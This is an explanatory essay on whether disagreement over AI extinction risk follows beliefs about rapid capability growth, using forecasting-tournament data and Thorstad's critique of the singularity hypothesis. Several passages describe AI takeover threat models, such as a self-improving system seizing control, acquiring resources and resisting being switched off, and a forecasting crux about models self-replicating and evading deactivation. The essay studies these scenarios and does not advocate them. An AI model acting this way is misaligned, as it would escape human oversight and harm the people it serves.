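# Whether disagreement over AI extinction risk follows beliefs about rapid AI capability growth

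## The forecasters, the risk and the meanings of rapid growth

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity this century differ by more than a hundredfold, even among people who have spent weeks on the question and read each other's arguments. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median member of the "concerned" group initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, while the median "skeptic" put it at 0.10%. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, this 250-fold gap overstates the distance between typical specialists and typical forecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from the institute's larger 2022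 tournament with the institute, reports median estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled generalists, about an eightfold difference.

Some critics say that high estimates of AI extinction risk come from people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly. Anyone choosing between the high and low estimates needs to know whether this is right. If belief in fast growth explains the gap, new evidence about the pace of AI progress is also evidence about whose estimate to use. If it doesn't, two people could agree about the pace and still disagree widely about the risk, and the choice between their estimates would depend on something other than pace.

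### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The category grew out of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), organizers who tracked accuracy systematically could identify individuals who did much better than the baselines. Researchers recruit domain experts for their knowledge of AI or of another threat, such as pandemics or nuclear war, regardless of their forecasting record.

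Neither a forecasting record nor expertise in AI risk qualifies people very well to answer this question. Superforecasters built their records mostly on geopolitics and economics, and Hadshar finds limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI, to distant dates or to unprecedented events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes more generally that superforecasting skill in one domain need not transfer to another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 AI risk specialists, cautions that specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters', and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do.

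Past accuracy has not so far shown which group is more likely to be right about long-run risk. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of those answers, reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field scored almost the same, and that the correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and view of long-run risk was close to zero. The labels "superforecaster" and "expert" also don't always match opinions about the risk, since two of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 study were domain experts.

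### What a probability of extinction means

A forecaster who gives extinction a 3% chance is stating a degree of confidence. For ordinary events, other people can check such statements by seeing whether roughly one in ten of the things a forecaster rates at 10% happen. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column on the fashion for quoting one's "probability of doom", recalls two remedies that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock found for vague prophecy. The first is to tie the prediction to an objective measure, and the second is to set a deadline and wait. Waiting does not work well for extinction, because nobody would be left to check a forecast that came true.

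Scoring the forecasts against the outcome also works poorly if everyone survives. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, an outcome to which the skeptic gave a 99.9% chance and the concerned forecaster 75%, the result favors the skeptic by a ratio of only 1.33 to 1, which is weak evidence after most of a century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and no reliable short-run proxies for long-run outcomes.

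People struggle to state very small probabilities consistently. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had thought about the topic before. That seems likely, but it is a guess, and the effect could still be very large. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

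Researchers report medians, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, partly because a few high forecasts can determine an average. In the tournament data that *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* examines, some participants put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and the lowest nonzero forecast is about one in 100 billion. If five people forecast 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 50%, their average is about 10%, but their median is 0.5%. Medians also beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation on the resolved questions, where the institute could check accuracy. They are less useful for explaining disagreement, because the person with a group's median date for advanced AI may not be the person with its median risk estimate, so a pair of medians does not show what any one person believes.

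### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the death of one person in ten

The figures above refer to two different outcomes. In the tournament, "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. In the 2023 study, "existential catastrophe" covered both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse, in which, starting before 2100 and for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The tournament also used the term "catastrophe" for a much milder outcome, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

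A disaster that killed a billion people in three years and was followed by recovery would count only as a catastrophe. If 100,000 people survived and their descendants never again numbered a million, that would be an existential catastrophe by the 2023 definition, but it would not have counted as extinction in the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 10% estimate for AI often appears beside these forecasts, uses a broader definition that covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could include futures in which nobody dies early.

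Forecasts differ a good deal depending on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Hadshar gives superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction, and experts' as 12%, four times their figure for extinction. Comparing forecasts of different outcomes can therefore make a disagreement look larger or smaller than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opens by contrasting a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which the institute attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The experts were answering about the death of one person in ten. Extinction is less likely than that, so the gap between Amodei and the experts is probably wider than it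 looks from these two figures.

### Conditional probability

The conditional probability of an event is the chance a person gives it on the supposition that something else is true. A person's overall estimate is an average of his or her conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each supposition is:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(not rapid) × P(catastrophe if not rapid)

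Here are three invented forecasters, where "rapid" stands for some agreed definition of rapid AI growth.

| | Chance of rapid growth | Risk if rapid | Risk if not rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Ben | 5% | 20% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Cleo | 50% | 3.8% | 2% | 2.9% |

Ada's 11% is half of 20% plus half of 2%. Ben and Cleo both arrive at 2.9%, so the last column doesn't show that they disagree with Ada for different reasons. Ben disagrees with her only about how likely rapid growth is, while Cleo thinks it is as likely as Ada does but that people would probably survive it. If growth does turn out to be rapid, Ada and Ben will both put the risk at 20%. Cleo will put it at 3.8%, and the gap between her and Ada will double from 8.1 to 16.2 percentage points.

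The critics claim, in effect, that real skeptics are like Ben. Testing that claim requires the middle columns or a substitute for them.

### Five beliefs that go by the name of rapid growth

One also needs to know what "rapid" refers to. People use the phrase for at least five different beliefs:

1. Fast progress in the next few years: AI systems will be able to do far more by about 2030 than they can now.
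2. An early date for human-level AI: systems that match people across most mental work will arrive within, say, two or three decades.
3. Recursive self-improvement: AI systems will do the work of improving AI, with each generation helping to build a better one.
4. A short interval from human-level to far superhuman AI: once machines draw level, they will pull a long way ahead within months or a few years.
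5. Explosive economic growth: world output will start to rise at rates with no precedent. A survey of participants after the 2022 tournament set the bar at more than 15% in a single year.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" combines recursive self-improvement with a very fast rise in capability, which may be why people often treat the two as one idea. Either can happen without the other. AI systems might design their successors but still have to wait for chips, power stations and long experiments, so self-improvement could take decades to raise capability much. Or the jump from human-level to far superhuman AI might be quick because people bought a great deal more computing power, without AI systems doing any of the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* presents the link as a belief held by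 some experts, who expect AI-driven improvements in AI development to lead to an explosion of capabilities.

The date AI reaches human level is also separate from how fast it improves. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2035 followed by fifty years of gradual improvement, or expect nothing until 2090 and then a leap within a year. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with skeptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned group. That question is more about power than ability, so it is only a rough guide to how fast the skeptics think AI would pull ahead.

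Early forecasts also do not seem to be confined to the more worried group. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The comparison is only suggestive, because these superforecasters were not matched to those who gave low extinction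 estimates in 2022.

The date a respondent gives can shift by decades depending on how such definitions are worded. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines matching humans at all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of human labor, a gap of about seventy years.

Beliefs about economic growth are the most loosely tied to the other beliefs about rapid growth. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everybody had underestimated technical progress. Most of the same forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then. An economy could also, in principle, grow explosively on cheap copies of AI workers that are only human-level. Hadshar reports that domain experts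 surveyed after the 2022 tournament gave different risk estimates for the two kinds of growth. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, but at 3% if there is a year of 15% economic growth by 2070. Only 23 experts answered, so the exact ratio means little.

### Accompanying, causing and requiring

"High estimates rest on belief in rapid self-improvement" can mean three things, and different evidence bears on each.

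The claim that disagreement over AI extinction risk follows beliefs about rapid capability growth may mean that people who give high estimates of the risk also tend to expect self-improvement. A survey that asks about both can establish this, but not much else, because a third factor might explain both answers. The Forecasting Research Institute noted when it announced the tournament's results that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological threats and nuclear war. Expectations about self-improving software are an unlikely reason to fear nuclear war. A more general sense of how fragile the world is may raise all of these estimates, and could also affect a person's view of AI progress.

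A stronger reading is that belief in rapid growth causes the high estimates, so people would lower their estimates if they gave it up. Conditional forecasts help test this. Ada's estimate falls from 11% to 2% when she assumes no rapid growth, so most of it depends on that belief. Real forecasters show a somewhat similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median LEAP expert puts the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

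A conditional forecast shows how much a person's estimate changes under a supposition, but the person may not think the supposed event causes the change in risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates this with an election. Forecasters might say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win only because they think a bad economy already under way would help the Democrats win and then persist. Similarly, a world of rapid AI progress might also be a world of frantic competition between states, and a forecaster could raise the risk because of the competition. Interpreting a conditional forecast therefore requires knowing the forecaster's reasons. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel gave a causal reason, which was that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

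A high estimate of extinction risk does not logically require a belief in rapid AI capability growth, so the strongest reading of the claim that disagreement over risk follows that belief is false. Some of the tournament's participants argued that people will hand AI control of critical systems because it is so much more efficient, that safety research is falling behind AI development, and that regulation will fail. All of that could happen with human engineers building every system at an ordinary pace, so someone could consistently give a high estimate on those grounds without expecting rapid growth. Other participants did appeal to recursive self-improvement, as a way for AI to gain the means of killing everyone or to reach very high ability suddenly. Most people who give high estimates might still have reached them through a belief in rapid growth, but only evidence about those people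 can show whether they did.

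## The two forecasting studies and how they measured disagreement

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute provide much of the evidence on whether real skeptics resemble Ben, who doubts that growth will be rapid, or Cleo, who thinks people would probably survive it. The first, a 2022 tournament, measured how far apart experts and superforecasters were. The second, a 2023 collaboration, brought together 22 people with opposed views for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed.

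### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some other accounts swap the two numbers, but either way the groups were about equal in size. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks, so only some were experts on AI.

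In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that people who debate AI policy rely on forecasts of the risk but seldom state the probability they start from. The institute wanted to record those probabilities. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

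*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between the groups over the tournament, despite these incentives. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The AI experts' median forecast for AI extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures for nuclear and biological extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI.

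The two sides may not have engaged with each other. Rosenberg and colleagues collected several complaints along these lines. Damien Laird wrote afterward that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them because they had too many other questions to answer. The institute designed its next study partly to see whether these complaints explained the result.

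### The collaboration

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023, and the institute published its report in March 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

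The institute recruited people for the opinions they already held. For the skeptics, it chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts from tournament participants who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% and had written good rationales. For the concerned group, it wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Three concerned participants began at 10% or lower, and two skeptics began above 1%, but the groups did not overlap. The highest initial estimate among the skeptics was 3%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 4%.

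Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group. The institute moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Skeptics chose to spend longer on their forecasts and also had more preparation to do. The institute asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The skeptics therefore probably had at least as much exposure to the other side's case as the concerned participants did.

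The two groups' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the study. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so their median rose while their mean fell.

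Some of the skeptics changed their estimates with little reasoning. One doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher. Another, unsure how many zeros belonged after the decimal point, removed one "with frankly very little in the way of logic." The difference between one chance in a million and one in a hundred million therefore means little here.

The two groups also disagreed when the question included catastrophes that would leave many survivors. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. The ratio between these answers is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is wider.

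### Four hypotheses

Rosenberg and colleagues organize their findings around four possible reasons for the disagreement:

1. Poor engagement: participants did not spend enough time on the question, were not good enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. Short-term expectations: the groups expect different things from AI, or from the response to it, by 2030.
3. Long-term expectations: they agree fairly well about 2030 but expect AI or society to develop differently afterward.
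4. Worldview: they differ over matters that go beyond AI, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

The collaboration most directly tested the hypothesis that poor engagement with the other side's arguments explained the disagreement. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's list of the other's arguments mostly matched the other group's own list. The report calls this "moderate evidence" against the hypothesis in its summary but "strong evidence" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list omitted its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics could repeat most of the concerned group's claims but may have missed how its members framed the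 problem.

The idea that disagreement about risk follows beliefs about rapid growth could concern either short-term or long-term expectations, depending on when the growth is supposed to happen. The report's example of the short-term hypothesis closely resembles the comparison between Ada and Ben. If people disagree about when AI will write code that improves itself, but agree that this would be very dangerous, they should give similar risk estimates once they suppose it has happened.

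To look for such points, participants and staff proposed about 250 candidate cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 quick questions, on which participants were to spend about ten minutes each, and four in-depth questions, which took about an hour. All but one concerned events by 2030, and the other concerned transformative growth by 2070. For each crux, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was.

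### Value of information

A crux matters to a person if they are quite unsure of the answer and learning it would change their estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these two conditions into a measure called the value of information, which is how much the person should expect their estimate to change when they learn the answer.

Measuring the change requires a way to compare a new estimate, q, with the old one, r. The report uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory. With logarithms in base 10, it is

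D(q, r) = q × log(q/r) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

This is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as q moves away from r. It also has a practical meaning. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability he or she gave to whatever happened. D is then the improvement a forecaster who now believes q expects from reporting q instead of r. The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers to the crux:

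Value of information = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does she will raise her estimate to 28%. Those three numbers determine what she must think if it doesn't. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%, so

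Risk if no = (20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%

The researchers filled in participants' missing estimates in this way. For Alice, moving from 20% to 28% gives a divergence of 0.00797, and moving from 20% to 15.7% gives 0.00267. Weighting these by 0.35 and 0.65 gives a value of information of about 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. The most informative question possible would be answered by a crystal ball that showed whether AI will cause the catastrophe. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that it would send her estimate to 100%, for which the divergence is log(1/0.2), or 0.699. There is an 80% chance that it would send her estimate to zero, for which the divergence is log(1/0.8), or 0.097. The average is

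0.2 × 0.699 + 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.217

This is the entropy of Alice's estimate, which measures how uncertain she is. Dividing 0.0045 by 0.217 gives 2.08%, which the report calls the "percent of maximum," so learning whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would be worth about a fiftieth as much to her as the crystal ball.

The ceiling is about seventy times lower for the skeptics, at roughly 0.0034 for a risk estimate of 0.1% compared with 0.24 for an estimate of 25%. A person who is nearly sure of the answer cannot expect to learn much. In particular, a skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

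The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because many participants were working with very small probabilities, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw measure gives the change from 15% to 18% a divergence of about 0.0015, nearly nine times that of the change from 0.1% to 0.2%. Dividing each divergence by its maximum possible value reverses the order, with the skeptic's change from 0.1% to 0.2% at 4.9% of the maximum and the change from 15% to 18% at 0.8%. These percentages are therefore better for comparing skeptics with concerned participants, though they still depend on a judgment that doubling a tiny risk is a big change of mind.

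The cruxes look modest by this standard. The median for participants' single best cruxes was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among skeptics. But questions about AI are usually far less informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had eight superforecasters rate the AI questions that drew the most forecasters on two public platforms. The best of these averaged 0.28% of the maximum, compared with 6.34% for the best question developed from interviews, mostly with experts. The collaboration's figures are probably somewhat too high, because choosing each person's best result from a long list of hasty forecasts will select some errors that happened to raise the score.

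### Value of discrimination

A crux can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination measures how much less they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. It adds the divergence in both directions, so that neither person's estimate counts as the correct one. For risk estimates a and b, the total can be written as

Disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

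where the odds of a are a/(1 − a). The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement after the crux resolves. If it is positive, the crux is "convergent" and should narrow the disagreement. If it is negative, the crux is "divergent" and should widen it.

The measure gives different results for the two kinds of skeptic among the invented forecasters in the earlier table. Ada and Ben agree on the risk if growth is rapid and on the risk if it isn't, so finding out whether it is would remove 100% of their disagreement. Ada and Cleo also agree on the risk if growth isn't rapid, but are much further apart if it is. Their result is about −30%, meaning that they should expect to disagree more after finding out. If beliefs about rapid growth explained the gap between the real forecasters, questions about rapid growth should be strongly convergent.

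The strongest convergent crux in the study was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild." ARC Evals, now METR, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. With 11 people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. Counting both its quick and in-depth versions, this question was the most convergent crux for 49 of the pairs. The next best question ranked first for only seven.

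The report illustrates the calculation with the pair whose percentage was the median for this crux. It calls the skeptic Blake and the member of the concerned group Yael.

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | Logarithmic disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crux resolves | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
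| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Weighted average afterward | | | 21.66 | 0.466 |

The last row needs a single probability for the crux, but Blake gave it 15% and Yael 31.5%. The researchers convert both to odds, multiply them, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 22.17%. Expected disagreement then falls from 0.493 to 0.466 on the logarithmic scale. Before rounding, the fall is about 0.026, or 5.3% of the original disagreement, close to the report's 5.35%.

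Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives 21.66, an expected reduction of 1.04 points (4.6%) instead of 1.22. The researchers seem to have taken 5.35% off 22.7, but that percentage comes from the logarithmic scale, where the gap need not shrink at the same rate as it does in points. This possible error doesn't change the conclusion that the crux would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

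The probability assigned to the crux matters more. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because Yael's possible future estimates must average out to the present one and Blake's barely change. Yael therefore has no reason to expect the gap to narrow. It narrows when the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that the evaluators are less likely to find anything, in which case Yael would be more reassured than Yael expects.

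The group medians show a similar pattern. If the evaluators found these capabilities, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median skeptic thought there was only a 1% chance they would find them. If they didn't, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 22.78%. So the crux is convergent mainly because a negative result would make the concerned group slightly less worried.

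Participants interpreted the question differently. Some in the concerned group would take a positive finding as mildly good news, because it would show that evaluators could catch the problem by 2030. Others thought this good news might cancel out the bad news that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. For a few pairs, the crux was divergent.

### How far to trust the crux results

The institute never asked for forecasts conditional on several cruxes at once, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement near-term events account for together. One crux accounts for about 5% of it. Five surprising developments might together account for much more of it than any one of them, or they might give people much the same information and add little to each other. The study's evidence against the short-term hypothesis is therefore weaker than the small individual percentages suggest.

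The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Participants forecast twice, once quickly and once in depth, whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The median concerned participant would have put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37% in the quick version and 17% in the in-depth version. After an hour's thought, an event that had been among the most alarming to the group became mildly reassuring. The researchers also dropped 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the report, participants changed their overall risk estimates during the study, so the same person may have a different starting point from one crux to the next.

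Each group had only 11 people, so chance also affects which cruxes rank highest. To see how much, the researchers repeatedly drew 11 people at random from each group, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the rankings each time. The concerned group's top few cruxes stayed near the top, but most of the skeptics' ranking was due to chance.

### What 22 selected people can show

Because the institute chose people for their opinions, the collaboration cannot show how common either opinion is. It also leaves out people with views in between. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction, which equals the highest forecast among the skeptics and is lower than every forecast in the concerned group.

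The study also cannot easily separate opinion from background. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants were all domain experts. These experts were found through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Any difference between the groups might come from their views on AI, their training or the people they talk to. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own similar sample. The groups may also differ in temperament. Skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, which the Forecasting Research Institute thinks may be a sign of greater conscientiousness.

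The way the institute recruited the concerned group could bias the study's results on rapid growth. The institute wanted people who could present the case for concern clearly, and it relied heavily on one funder's contacts to find them. If people in that circle tend to expect very fast AI progress, the study will make high risk estimates and belief in rapid growth look more closely linked than they are among worried people in general.

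Choosing people from opposite ends of the range of risk estimates should exaggerate any difference that goes along with those estimates, so agreement between the two groups is more informative than disagreement. If both groups answer a question similarly, that question is unlikely to explain why their risk estimates differ, at least for these 22 people.

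## The view that high estimates depend on rapid self-improvement

Some critics attribute high extinction estimates to a belief in self-improving AI. Their view has some historical basis, because the best-known argument that AI could kill everyone starts with a machine that designs better machines and depends on this happening quickly.

### From self-improvement to extinction

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the first part of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind," in a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) quotes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

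That passage doesn't explain why anyone would die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the rest. As Thorstad reconstructs it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems that improve themselves will soon be far more capable than people. Bostrom thinks this will very probably take somewhere between minutes and a few years.
2. Because the change is so fast, one project will get far enough ahead for its system to take control of the world.
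3. A highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so it need not care about people.
4. Resources and survival help with most goals, so the system would probably have reason to take what people need and to stop them from interfering.

Speed matters most in the second step. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

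Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. Engineers usually make a technology safer by seeing how it fails and fixing it, which requires failures that people survive and enough time to respond. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives several reasons self-improvement could remove both. It would speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's response. Bigger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single system with bad goals could corrupt all its successors. A company might discover such goals when a system steals some money if growth is slow, but if growth is fast, the first clear sign might come from a system that nobody can switch off.

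At least one public disagreement seems to fit this account. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the dispute between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is optimistic, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is not, to different forecasts. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that developers can improve safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves in ways that invalidate any safety guarantee. But he also argues that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, which would be hard no matter how quickly AI improves.

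### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad challenges the first step, the "singularity hypothesis." He defines this as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. By then, AI systems would be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and would control humanity's future.

This is a demanding definition. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most proponents assume growth will be faster than exponential. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

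Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Claims of such extreme growth need unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model of world population projected that it would become infinite by 2026.
- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
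- Physical limits get in the way. Factories and power supplies take time to build, and the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom supposed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvements get easier as systems get better. Thorstad replies that maintaining the pace of chip improvement from 1971 to 2014 required research effort to grow about eighteenfold.

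These are good reasons not to assume an explosion, but the argument about ideas can't rule one out. AI systems might multiply the number of researchers faster than the problems get harder. Ord sets out a standard growth model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips is fixed. Greater efficiency allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, so the rate of improvement is proportional to

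A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is instead 0.9, each doubling takes about 15% longer. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth accelerates only in the first. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with a model of several sectors, in which automating research offsets diminishing returns and lets progress in one sector help the others.

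The dispute is therefore partly about numbers that nobody knows very well. Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper and "undersupported" in the abstract of the published version. "Undersupported" is easier to defend, but he still writes in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

### How far the inference about risk goes

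Thorstad concludes that "denying the singularity hypothesis is a promising strategy for combatting the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument." Without very fast growth, it is harder to see why one system would get so far ahead of everyone else, or why it would have the extraordinary abilities that Bostrom describes.

Thorstad leaves open whether some argument for AI extinction could succeed without the singularity hypothesis. He commends attempts to build one, but describes three difficulties for them. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so one system is less likely to take over. If AI is less powerful, someone has to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe at all, and he notes that even the deliberate misuse of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. If the danger is further away, there is less reason to work on it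 now. This third difficulty is mainly about urgency, but a delay would also tend to lower the risk before 2100.

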